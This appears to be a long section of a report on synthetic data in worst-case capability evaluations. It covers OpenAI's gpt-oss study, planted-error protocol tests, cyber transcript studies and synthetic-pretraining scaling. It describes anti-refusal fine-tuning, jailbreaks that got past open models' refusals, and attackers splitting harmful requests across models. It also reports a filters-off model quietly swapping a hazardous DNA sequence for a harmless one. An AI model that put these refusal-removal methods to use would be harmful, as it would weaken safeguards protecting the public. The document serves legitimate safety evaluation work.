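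An evasive generator, given the bread passage from the previous section and asked how long a dough takes to double at 16 °C, might answer that cold dough rises more slowly and that the baker should follow a tested recipe. This answer doesn't contradict the passage, so a check for errors would let it through, but it leaves out the figure of three hours. In supervised fine-tuning, the target model would learn to give the same sort of answer, which may be worse than having no item at all. In reward training, the item would be useless because its answer key contains nothing definite to match.

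Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 leading models tended to hedge but still help on the riskiest prompts, and a simple count of refusals misses these vague answers.

SecureBio observed another quiet failure, in which the first filters-off variant of GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes replaced the hazardous DNA sequence in its task with a harmless one and carried on. A generator that made a similar substitution in a source document would produce questions about a different subject, though the answers might still be correct.

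Evaluators could detect vague items by adapting CAISI's method for testing safeguards, which checks whether the model complied and what percentage of a list of keywords relevant to the question its answer contains. The two measures can diverge. On malicious cybersecurity requests, the most effective published jailbreak (a prompt written to get past a model's refusals) tended to reduce the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. An evaluator could list the quantities, names and steps in each source passage and count how many appear in the answer. This count wouldn't measure accuracy, so someone would still have to check that the details are correct.

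### What the document supplies and what the generator adds

A generator with no refusals and wide knowledge can cause the opposite problem by adding information that isn't in the passage. Asked about the dough at 16 °C, it might answer that doubling takes about three hours and add that the dough can rise overnight in a refrigerator. The addition is true and useful, but it comes from the generator's training.

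The source of the answers in the training data affects what a test result means. Suppose a closed helpful-only model writes questions and answers from public papers, and an open-weight model scores higher after an evaluator trains it on them. If the answers kept to the papers, the gain shows what someone could teach the open-weight model from public literature. If the answers went beyond the papers, part of the gain comes from the closed model's knowledge, and someone with the same papers but a less knowledgeable generator might not get the same result.

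An evaluator can estimate how much the generator's additions contribute by training two copies of the target model on the same questions, one with answers limited to what the documents support and the other with the full answers. If the model scored 40% before training, 46% with the supported answers and 55% with the full ones, the last nine points would depend on the additions. It doesn't matter here whether the generator could have produced the supported content without the documents, because anyone who has the documents can find it there.

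The separation can't be complete, because the generator also selects which facts to ask about, and selecting them well may take expertise that no check against the document would detect. Separation is even harder for worked reasoning, because papers rarely spell out every step and the generator has to fill in the rest.

The troubleshooting items for gpt-oss combine knowledge from source documents with knowledge from the model that generated them. The protocols came from the internet, as Wallace and colleagues describe. Inserting plausible and consequential errors required further knowledge, which came from o3. An evaluator could have a public open-weight model write a second set from the same documents. If the target model gained about as much from that set, o3's additional knowledge contributed little.

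### Who can use which generator

Developers have the widest choice because they can make helpful-only versions of their own models, switch their filters on and off, and use models they have not yet released.

Outside evaluators depend on the access developers give them. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) list helpful-only versions and switchable filters among the forms of access a developer could grant. They found that evaluators' access is inconsistent and often lasts days, not weeks. Two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

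SecureBio reports that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026 with the biology filters off. For GPT-6.2 Astra, it also received the helpful-only variant, which OpenAI has not released. It gained access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Government institutes do not always test helpful-only models. CAISI, for example, left every model's trained refusals in place when it tested the capabilities of GLM-5.2 and American models.

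SecureBio used its access to measure what the model could do and what it refused. A developer might be more reluctant to let an outsider use the same variant to generate training data. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could misuse a helpful-only model directly. A training set would add thousands of hazardous answers that someone could copy. Time is also a constraint, because a model can write thousands of items in a day but specialists need much longer to check them.

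Attackers can use publicly available models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI left the American models' filters on for these questions, so the comparison reflects what the public can use. An attacker who needs a model to generate data can choose between a stronger closed model that refuses often and a somewhat weaker open one that refuses less.

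The data can also come from more than one model. Marshall and colleagues warn that people may exploit differences in what models refuse by giving one model a request that another has declined. Gaps in one model's output matter less if the models refuse different requests.

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 as an upper estimate of what attackers could get from the closed model by evading its refusals or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This estimate may be too high, because attackers would have to extract every detail from a model trained to withhold it. Such differences in access affect how far a test result applies to real attackers.

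## Synthetic data in published biology and cyber tests

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss remains the most detailed published worst-case test that used synthetic data. For biology, the company made laboratory protocols with planted errors. For cybersecurity, it made transcripts of a stronger model solving security challenges. Neither dataset clearly made gpt-oss more capable. Other teams have reported larger gains from similar data, but mostly with weaker models or on tests that closely resembled the training set.

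### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the study in mid-2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models. It wanted to know whether an attacker could train the model past the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It also tested whether the release would offer attackers much that other open-weight models did not. In their ICLR 2026 paper, Wallace and colleagues conclude that the new harm from the release is limited.

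The study assumes a capable attacker with a seven-figure compute budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this attacker as someone who understands machine learning, has strong infrastructure for fine-tuning and can collect data on harmful subjects. OpenAI probably had better tools than most such attackers would, because it used the reinforcement learning software that it uses to train its reasoning models.

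OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then made separate versions for biology and cybersecurity. The biology version learned to search the web while reasoning and was trained on public question sets, specialists' material and synthetic protocols. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges in a terminal, where it could run commands and see the results.

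Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss's results with those of o3 and three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. They used jailbreak prompts to get past those three models' refusals, but did not fine-tune them or let them browse the web. The comparison therefore favours gpt-oss, and any lead it has over the three models may come partly from fine-tuning and browsing.

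Even so, o3 scored higher than gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, and on most of them at least one other open-weight model came close to gpt-oss or beat it. Fine-tuning helped mainly by removing refusals. On the written biology answers, the released model scored zero, and anti-refusal training alone, which taught it no biology, raised the score to 62.5%. Adding browsing raised it to 66.9%, and adding the extra biology data raised it to 71.5%. The expert baseline was about 20%, but Qwen 3 Thinking reached 76.8% without fine-tuning.

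### Errors planted in laboratory protocols

In early experiments the model was furthest below human experts at debugging protocols, which OpenAI measures with ProtocolQA. The research organisation FutureHouse published the original multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require short written answers. Each question presents a common published protocol with a serious error added, describes the failed result and asks how to fix the procedure. OpenAI gave the test to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. Their median score was 42%, and OpenAI also uses a stricter expert baseline of 54%.

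METR, which reviewed the method alongside SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, had a further reason to concentrate on ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not passed the expert baseline. A model's score on it might therefore decide whether OpenAI placed the model at the High level. In its October 2025 review, METR marked six of its 17 recommendations as urgent. One was to fine-tune the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA.

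OpenAI responded with the synthetic set. It had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

The terms of the review may have favoured synthetic data. OpenAI limited the reviewers to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days using data it could obtain. Specialists could hardly have written and checked a large set of faulty protocols in that time. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

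Another urgent recommendation was to check ProtocolQA itself. An earlier version had overstated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. By METR's count, the company carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance but did not disclose them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large a gain in the ProtocolQA score from better training data would have changed the company's verdict.

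The table gives the percentage of correct answers on ProtocolQA and on TroubleshootingBench, a second debugging test that OpenAI built for the study. The model scores come from charts by Wallace and colleagues. In the first four rows, each row after the first adds one step to the row above.

| Model or group | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 26.5 | 23.0 |
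| + anti-refusal training | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| + web browsing | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| + extra biology data | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| Helpful-only o3 with browsing | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Expert baseline | 54 | 36.4 |

On each test, the extra data closed roughly a tenth of the remaining distance to the expert baseline. Even that may be noise. The gain on ProtocolQA amounts to about three questions out of 108, and the gain on TroubleshootingBench to about half a question out of 52. For a model that answers a fraction $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of the score is at most about

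$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

This gives 4.3 percentage points for ProtocolQA and 6 for TroubleshootingBench. Some of the error, but probably not all, cancels out when two versions of a model answer the same questions. The ProtocolQA score also fell by four points after anti-refusal training, although OpenAI had checked that refusals were not affecting the test. That training had nothing to do with protocols, yet it changed the score more than the biology data did.

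The fourth row also combines the synthetic protocols with the rest of the extra data. Neither the study's main text nor its appendices compare results with and without the synthetic protocols. In its model card, OpenAI mentions testing data similar to ProtocolQA "to confirm no harmful uplift", but gives no figures. The synthetic protocols may have produced the whole gain or none of it, or they may have offset damage from another part of the mixture. To find out, OpenAI would have needed two training runs that differed only in the synthetic protocols, and would have had to repeat both several times because the effects are so small.

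The extra data showed no sign of a wider benefit on outside tests. It changed scores on four SecureBio biology tests by between −1.8 and +0.3 points. The score fell from 38.2% to 36.4% on the virology troubleshooting test, which covers material close to what the synthetic protocols were meant to teach.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another team might do better, since their training data was fairly small and had gaps. They also note that many harmful abilities depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, so further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more than reinforcement learning did. That could matter for questions about dangerous pathogens, but it is a less convincing explanation for ProtocolQA, which uses common laboratory procedures that such a filter would probably have kept.

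### Training on a weakness or training for the test

An attacker who needed help with failed experiments would train the model on failed experiments, so an evaluator who leaves out such data may understate the danger. But a higher score becomes weaker evidence of capability the more closely the training data imitates the test. A model that has practised on many protocols with one altered step may learn to score well by spotting the step that seems out of place, without understanding the experiment.

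The low ProtocolQA score suggests that this particular training did not teach gpt-oss to debug experiments, though better data might have. Practice for a test normally inflates the score, so a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. If the score had jumped to 50%, it would have been hard to tell whether gpt-oss had learned to debug experiments or to spot o3's alterations.

The outside reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from OpenAI's risk criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that removing it would leave a major gap, and added TroubleshootingBench. For this test, OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. Procedures adapted from a publication had to differ significantly from it in several steps. The scientists then wrote three questions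 about each procedure, in which someone carries out a step badly and the experiment fails.

Many of these questions depend on practical handling that written protocols rarely explain. A breadmaking equivalent would involve an unpublished family recipe and a baker who handles the risen dough too roughly. The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and 52 passed review by other experts. Twelve independent experts then answered one question on each of the 52 protocols, and OpenAI used their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its threshold.

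A model is unlikely to have seen the TroubleshootingBench protocols before, and scientists rather than o3 chose the errors, so a gain on this test would have been better evidence of real skill than a gain on ProtocolQA. But the task is much like the synthetic training data, because both involve finding a planted error. The test also has only 52 questions, too few to detect small effects. The ProtocolQA score rose by more than the TroubleshootingBench score, as it would if gpt-oss had learned only the format, but the difference is too small to count as evidence.

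Both tests are still in use. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published on 30 October, lists them among its biology evaluations.

Models can learn to find planted errors very well when the same process produces the training and test errors. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) used language models to help introduce four kinds of error into ordinary biology protocols: an unsuitable operation, the wrong material, an invalid condition, or a step that relies on something that hasn't been done yet. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to mark each step as correct or faulty, and tested it on 2,649 protocols from the same collection.

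They scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged steps that contain a planted error with the share of planted errors that the model flags. The trained model scored 76.9, while Llama-3.1-8B, the general model they built it from, scored 14.7. The best general model in the comparison, Qwen3.8-flash-next, scored 57.7, and OpenAI's GPT-6-luna scored 47.8.

GPT-6-luna found 57% of the planted errors, but only 41% of the steps it flagged contained one. Some of its other flags may have been valid, since a model loses marks for pointing out a real weakness in the original protocol. The specialised model had learned which kinds of error the answer key counts. An evaluator can therefore train a model to find planted errors, but the test does not measure whether the model would also find mistakes that people make by accident.

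*LabCompiler* (2026) provides a way to check whether training on planted errors also helps a model with real ones. Its test material contains 2,000 protocols with planted errors and a separate set of 259 protocols with real mistakes made by student teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Experts later identified and corrected the students' mistakes. An evaluator could train a model on planted errors and compare its improvement on the two sets. If it improved on the planted errors but hardly at all on the students' mistakes, it would mostly have learned how the errors were planted. Students may make simpler mistakes than experienced scientists, so even a good result would not show how useful the model is to an expert.

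### Transcripts of solved security challenges

In cybersecurity, OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning, with little effect. On professional-level challenges, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original model, within the margin of error, and three percentage points lower than o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks. That result is now dated because Kimi K3 has completed a different simulated attack.

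Wallace and colleagues then tried synthetic data. They had an internal precursor of o3 attempt the high-school and uncategorised training challenges, and kept the transcripts of its successes, including its reasoning, the commands it ran and the computer's replies. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts brought no improvement, possibly because gpt-oss was learning to write like the other model rather than to solve problems like it. To reduce the difference in style, they had gpt-oss put each message into its own words, but training on the reworded version did not help either.

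The paper explains the cyber results by comparing them with biology, where most of the gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser. The released gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help. The browser also added little. Even after training with it, the model did not try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped it make progress in only 4%.

Most of the model's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged time limits, spent too long on slow commands, used its tools badly and abandoned promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for general tool use, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more practice on security challenges added little.

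This explains the reinforcement learning result better than it explains why the transcripts didn't help, since a stronger model's successes should include good examples of managing time and persisting with a promising approach. But the transcripts came from easier challenges than the professional ones in the test, and keeping only the successes would have skewed the set further toward easy challenges. The transcripts may therefore include few cases where the solver had to recover from a bad start.

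gpt-oss may also have had little to learn from the precursor. After training, it scored only three points below the finished o3 on professional challenges, and the precursor, an earlier version of o3, was probably weaker than the finished model. Wallace and colleagues did not test either possibility, and they describe their data as incomplete. For example, it covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software.

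### Larger gains in other cyber studies

Synthetic transcripts worked much better in *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Competitors in capture-the-flag contests often publish write-ups of their solutions, but the vulnerable systems they attacked are seldom available afterwards. Zhuo and colleagues therefore had one model play the competitor and another play the computer. Only the second model had the write-up, which it used to work out how the computer would plausibly respond. They trained several open-weight models on 9,464 of the resulting transcripts, excluding the contests from which the test challenges were drawn.

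Zhuo and colleagues' best model, a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, went from solving 22.0% of 323 test challenges to solving 33.4%. It solved 37 more challenges, with 15 at high-school level, 17 at university level and 5 at professional level, where it had previously solved 2 out of 40. They suggest that professional challenges need more sophisticated reasoning, which transcripts that nobody has checked against a real system may not capture.

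These models started from a much lower level than gpt-oss. The most extreme case, a small model that another team had trained for software engineering, solved none of the challenges at first because it could not follow the instructions. After training on the transcripts, it solved 16.7%. Much of that gain must have come from learning the basics of working in the test environment. This supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss gained little because it already had most of the general skills that models learn from such transcripts.

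The two studies also count success differently. In Zhuo and colleagues' main results, the model gets one attempt at each challenge, whereas in OpenAI's main cyber measure, a challenge is solved if the model succeeds at least once in 12 attempts. If training raises a model's chance of solving a particular challenge from 20% to 40% per attempt, its expected score for a single attempt doubles, but its chance of at least one success in 12 independent attempts rises only from $1 - 0.8^{12}$, or 93%, to $1 - 0.6^{12}$, or more than 99%. A model can therefore become more reliable with little change in its score on OpenAI's measure. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the studies' results, because the *Cyber-Zero* models still outperformed the originals when Zhuo and colleagues allowed up to five attempts.

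*CyberForge* (August 2026) used a method closer to OpenAI's planted protocol errors. Researchers inserted security flaws into existing software, had a teacher model work on the resulting tasks, and then trained open-weight Gemma 4 models on its transcripts. A program can often confirm that an inserted software flaw has the intended effect, while confirming an error in a laboratory protocol may take an experiment.

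The table gives the percentage of tasks solved. SEC-bench uses the same programming languages as the training data, and PatchEval uses different ones.

| Target model | Teacher | SEC-bench | PatchEval, strict scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | None | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4-mini | 16.7 | 12.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | None | 58.0 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Itself | 64.7 | 12.4 |
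| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5.4-mini | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, untrained | None | 74.0 | 13.0 |

The larger Gemma model could already solve most of the SEC-bench tasks, yet it gained almost 15 points. Synthetic transcripts can therefore help some capable models, despite OpenAI's null result. The gain seems to depend on how far the teacher is ahead of the student. The teacher, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 16 points higher than the larger Gemma model on SEC-bench, and training closed most of that gap. On PatchEval, the teacher led by less than one point, and the larger Gemma model gained only 2.6 points. The smaller Gemma model started far behind the teacher on PatchEval and almost caught up.

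This pattern fits the suspicion that gpt-oss had little to learn from o3's precursor, but there are exceptions. The larger Gemma model gained 6.7 points on SEC-bench from its own transcripts, so a model can benefit without a stronger teacher. The smaller Gemma model remained far behind GPT-5.4-mini on SEC-bench, perhaps because it was too small to use what the transcripts contained. The larger model's gains were also much smaller on PatchEval, so some of what it learned may apply only to the kind of task in its training set.

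An evaluator who repeated OpenAI's cyber test today would have more public material to work with. *CyberFactory* (2026) provides an open-source framework for building tasks, writing transcripts and training models, along with OpenAegis, a security model trained with it. Attackers can use the same framework, so a worst-case test that omits synthetic transcripts because they did not help gpt-oss could miss an improvement that is now easier to obtain.

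## What larger synthetic sets add, and where they stop helping

OpenAI's training data for gpt-oss was fairly small, so a larger set might have raised the scores further, depending on what the extra items contained. An evaluator can enlarge a training set by adding documents, covering more of the facts in the documents already used, or writing more versions of facts already covered. These methods affect the target model differently, but a count of items or tokens does not distinguish between them.

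### Documents, facts and wordings

Suppose a shelf of baking manuals contains 1,000 separate facts, and each question tests one of them, chosen at random. A single question misses a given fact with probability 1 − 1/1,000, so $n$ questions all miss it with probability of about $e^{-n/1000}$. For $F$ facts, the expected number that at least one question covers is

$$F\left(1 - e^{-n/F}\right)$$

A set of 1,000 questions covers about 63% of the facts, and a set of 3,000 covers about 95%. The first thousand questions add 632 facts, while the third thousand add only 86.

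Questions that repeat a fact may still be useful, because a model usually needs several wordings before it can recall something, as the experiment with invented people showed. A set can cover nearly every fact and still have too few wordings of most of them. After 3,000 random questions, only about 185 of the 1,000 baking facts would have five questions or more. Giving 95% of the facts that many would take about 9,150 questions.

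New documents increase $F$. If the evaluator adds a second set of documents with another 1,000 facts and keeps to 3,000 questions, the questions cover about 1,554 facts instead of 950. But that is only 78% of the 2,000 available facts, and each fact gets fewer wordings than before.

Real generators do not sample facts at random. Suppose 200 of the first 1,000 facts are prominent, and the generator writes 80% of its questions about those 200.

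| Questions | Facts covered, random choice | Facts covered, preference for prominent facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 373 |
| 3,000 | 950 | 622 |
| 11,000 | 1,000 | 949 |

The preference for prominent facts means that covering 95% of the facts takes nearly four times as many questions. After 3,000 questions, prominent facts have an average of 12 questions each, while the others average fewer than one.

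*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) measured this effect by recording which passages a model's questions drew on. In every collection and for every size of generator, coverage rose quickly and then levelled off as later questions drew on passages already used. Larger generators covered more passages before levelling off. Varying the instructions also increased coverage, but different instructions often led to questions about the same passages.

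A generator's questions may miss what matters most in a document. *Savaal* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o wrote 20 questions about the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Many of the questions overlooked the paper's key ideas, and one was about a basic property of a standard training method that the paper only used. Batches of 20 often contained duplicates even when the instructions forbade repetition. In a worst-case test, a generator with these flaws would mostly train the target model on material it had already learned and seldom cover the obscure details.

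Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, measured the effect of uneven coverage. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 million questions from Wikipedia and on several expanded versions of that set. On a test of rarely mentioned facts, the model scored 10.2% without this training and 11.1% with the original questions. Expanding the set without controlling its topics brought the score to 12.1%, while expanding it with a chosen spread across subjects brought it to 16.4%. In another comparison with equal numbers of tokens, the spread alone changed the model's loss on knowledge questions by up to 24.6%. However, the generator added related facts from its own memory during the expansion, so the results do not come only from better use of Wikipedia.

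### EntiGraph and the first measured scaling curve

In their 2024 paper on synthetic continued pretraining, Yang and colleagues kept the source documents fixed and measured how much a model learned as they increased the amount of synthetic text. The documents were 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They were obscure enough that GPT-4 correctly answered only 51.3% of multiple-choice questions about them from memory, compared with 86.1% when it had the relevant text.

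Their method, EntiGraph, has a generator list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how pairs and triples of them are related there. From the bread passage, it might list temperature, doubling time and dense loaves. A text on temperature and dense loaves would explain why a warm-kitchen schedule fails in a cold kitchen, which a reader would otherwise have to infer from separate parts of the passage.

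GPT-4 Turbo wrote 455 million tokens in this way, 350 times the length of the originals. Yang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on this synthetic text, then asked it 4,609 four-option questions without giving it the originals. Its accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Over most of the range, each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size required as much new text as had already been used.

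If the model guesses whenever it does not know the answer, and a quarter of its guesses are right, then the trained model knew about 42% of the answers, up from 19% before training. The untrained model did better than the trained one, with a raw score of 60.4%, when software retrieved relevant passages from the books and added them to its input. Training therefore provided about 80% of the improvement that retrieval did. Using both gave a raw score of 62.6%.

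Training on the original texts alone left the model worse than before. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection may have damaged its general ability, and that seeing each fact worded only one way taught it little. Paraphrases helped, but much more slowly than EntiGraph. The team stopped producing them at 38 million tokens because EntiGraph was already clearly ahead.

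Yang returned to these results in his 2026 thesis and asked whether GPT-4 had passed on its own knowledge. He generated the data with Llama 3.1 8B instead, a model about as capable as the one being trained. Accuracy was lower at every dataset size but rose at the same rate, and with 334 million tokens it exceeded GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy when answering from memory. Most of the growth therefore came from the documents, though accuracy started higher with GPT-4 as the generator. The method also improved accuracy on 15 lecture transcripts from technical online courses, but by less, from 48.3% to 53.9%.

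Yang's analysis also helps explain why the paraphrases did so little. Only 0.5% of the eight-token sequences in the paraphrases also appeared in the source, compared with 0.2% for the EntiGraph texts. The paraphrases clearly used new wording, but they kept presenting the same facts in the same relations. This measure compares each text only with its source, so it would not show whether the paraphrases resembled one another.

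EntiGraph adds no facts of its own in principle. In Yang's account it "rearranges" the documents' knowledge into a form that is easier to learn. He and his colleagues formalised this with a model of entities and the links between them. The documents state some links directly, and each synthetic text can supply a further link if a chain of stated ones leads to it. After $t$ texts, the share of links the model knows is about

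$$p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu_k (1 - a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the documents state, and $C$ is the further share that chains can supply. Links in group $k$ make up a fraction $\mu_k$ of that further share, and each new text supplies any given link in the group with probability $a_k$. This is the earlier coverage formula with a different rate for each group. Easy links appear quickly and hard ones slowly, so coverage grows steadily at first, then for a long stretch rises by about the same amount with each doubling of the number of texts, and finally levels off.

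The height of the plateau depends on the documents. In a large collection where each entity has three stated links on average, chains of links connect about 88% of all pairs of entities. With 1.5 links on average, they connect about 34%, and adding more text won't connect the rest. The formula fits the measured curve closely up to 455 million tokens, but a flexible curve can do that without predicting where the plateau will be.

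### Why the curves flatten

Other teams have used larger sets and found that several methods plateau. Lin and colleagues compared paraphrases, questions and answers, and Active Reading, their method of varied study strategies, at up to 4 billion words each. Results from paraphrases levelled off early. Questions and answers did well at first but also levelled off, while results from Active Reading were still improving at 4 billion words.

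Lin and colleagues checked whether better coverage explained the difference. They took 100 test questions and had a model judge whether the synthetic texts contained the answers. With every method, most answers appeared within 75 synthetic texts per document. The synthetic questions and answers covered the most, yet the target model learned less from them than from Active Reading. Active Reading's texts were much less repetitive, so variety is the likelier explanation, though the comparison does not prove it. If so, the generators ran out of new ways to present the facts after they had covered most of them.

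By contrast, when Lin and colleagues added other Wikipedia articles, to 4 and then 16 times the original number, the model's accuracy on questions about the original articles fell substantially. It often gave a plausible wrong answer, such as someone who won the award in a different year. The team recovered the loss by changing how it trained the model, and then applied Active Reading to all 6 million articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on a hard test of obscure facts, up from 7.3% and close to the 24.9% of a model more than 80 times its size. But the same method had reached 66% on a large subset of those questions when the model trained on only the relevant articles. An evaluator who adds documents to cover a field more broadly may therefore get a lower score on any one part of it.

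*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested four methods on Yang and colleagues' books, including EntiGraph and Active Reading, and found that gains leveled off for all of them. With up to 700 million tokens, even the best method stayed 4.6% below retrieval in relative terms. Using a generator with 70 billion parameters instead of 8 billion improved the rewritten documents but hardly changed the value of the questions and answers.

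Accuracy plateaued with each kind of data alone, but the model had not reached the limit of what it could learn. When Han and colleagues combined questions with rewritten documents, accuracy kept rising to 67.0%, slightly above retrieval. It rose even faster when each rewritten document had to focus on a particular question, which supports their view that the generator had been repeating the same topics. Questions about unrelated medical records also helped the model learn from the books, so some of the benefit of synthetic questions comes from practice in recalling facts.

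The amount of synthetic text needed also depends on the size of the target model. Han and colleagues estimate from fitted curves that a 1.7-billion-parameter model would need synthetic text 813 times the length of the originals to match retrieval, while a 14-billion-parameter model would need 102 times. Most of the studies here used models of about 8 billion parameters, so their token counts are a poor guide for the much larger open-weight models that evaluators now test.

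*SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on the same books, using 455 million synthetic tokens for each method. Its own method, also called SPA, applies seven fixed instructions, such as to write a case study or a discussion between two readers.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.3 |
| Active Reading | 51.8 |
| Questions and answers | 52.3 |
| EntiGraph | 56.2 |
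| SPA | 57.0 |

The EntiGraph figure comes from the original study, which used a different generator. Active Reading did slightly worse here than plain questions and answers, whereas Lin and colleagues had found it far better on Wikipedia. Han and colleagues also found questions and answers more efficient than Active Reading when an 8-billion-parameter model generated both. They suspect that the questions in Lin and colleagues' comparison did poorly because the answers lacked explanations. How the methods rank therefore depends on the material, the generator and format details, and an evaluator cannot use a plateau in one study to predict one in another.

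Tang and colleagues also tested a generator that another team had trained by reinforcement learning to write whatever most improved the target model's answers. On 200 short Wikipedia passages, its data gave the best results while the synthetic set was small, but the gains levelled off early. With 120 million tokens, the target model scored 74.2%, compared with 89.6% for ordinary questions and answers and 91.3% for SPA. The generator's texts had become much more alike than those of any other method. Its training had apparently led it to repeat a few successful patterns, which helped only until the target model had learned what it could from them.

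Accuracy in that experiment also plateaued for a more ordinary reason. SPA raised it from 31.3% without training to 87.7% with 22 million tokens, and the next 98 million added less than four points. The model scored 91.4% when given the passages, so there was almost no room left to improve.

### What volume cannot supply

A generator can combine information from the source documents, but it can't recover information missing from them. The bread passage doesn't mention flour, so even a million questions based only on it would not teach a model how rye dough behaves. Anything about rye would have to come from the generator's own training or be made up. A larger set may make this gap harder to notice, because a model trained on thousands of bread questions will answer one about rye fluently even without that information. To find such gaps, evaluators need test questions whose answers they know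 are missing from the source documents.

Hands-on knowledge is often missing because nobody wrote it down. An experienced baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, but the passage includes only the instruction to let it double. Much of the laboratory handling that TroubleshootingBench tests is similarly unwritten, so generating more questions from published protocols would mainly restate what those protocols already contain. Interviews with practitioners could supply some of the missing knowledge, but that would mean adding a new source.

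A model can also learn facts without being able to work with them. In Lin and colleagues' test on financial filings, Active Reading raised accuracy from 4% to 66% on questions that mainly required finding a piece of information. The gain was much smaller across the full set of questions, which included calculation and reasoning. Without that training, the model answered fewer than half of the full set correctly even when given the filing, so missing facts were only part of its difficulty. Yang likewise writes that EntiGraph taught a model facts about its documents but did not change its underlying capability, as measured by how well it predicts text in general.

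Synthetic text can still teach a model to connect facts. Tang and colleagues raised one model's accuracy from 61% to 87% on questions that require information from several news articles. However, the articles contained everything needed to answer the questions, and the model's high score before this training suggests that many questions were easy to guess.

Long tasks that depend on feedback are harder to learn from documents, because published solutions usually leave out most of the failed attempts. Someone trying for 20 hours to break into a test network has to notice when an approach is failing, work out why and decide whether to persist. In OpenAI's tests, gpt-oss often failed at this, and more security questions would not have let it practice responding to the results of its own actions. That practice requires a system that responds, such as the running software in cybersecurity exercises.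 In biology, the feedback may have to come from a laboratory.

### Safety claims measured in tokens

Some developers try to make open-weight models resistant to retraining, and researchers often express that resistance as the number of tokens needed to restore a missing ability. If 455 million tokens of EntiGraph text taught a model much that the original books had not, then the number of tokens needed depends on the form of the text.

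Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026), for example, tested a method called *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a hazardous field. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the pretraining data and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to predict some of those documents badly. Afterwards they fine-tuned it on articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and counted how many tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed text as well as a model that had never been restricted. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

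| Parameters (millions) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then unlearning after pretraining | DETER | DETER relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.1× |
| 224 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.1× |
| 521 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.5× |
| 1,030 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.4× |

The improvement over filtering was large and grew with model size, while general ability declined little. At the largest size, 2.09 million tokens was only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and not much more than the 1.3 million tokens in Yang and colleagues' books. Glarou and Jaggi point out that every model they tested reached the unrestricted model's level, and that their results may not extend to larger models or hazardous subjects. Meta's Muse Spark Open has nearly 800 times as many parameters as their largest model.

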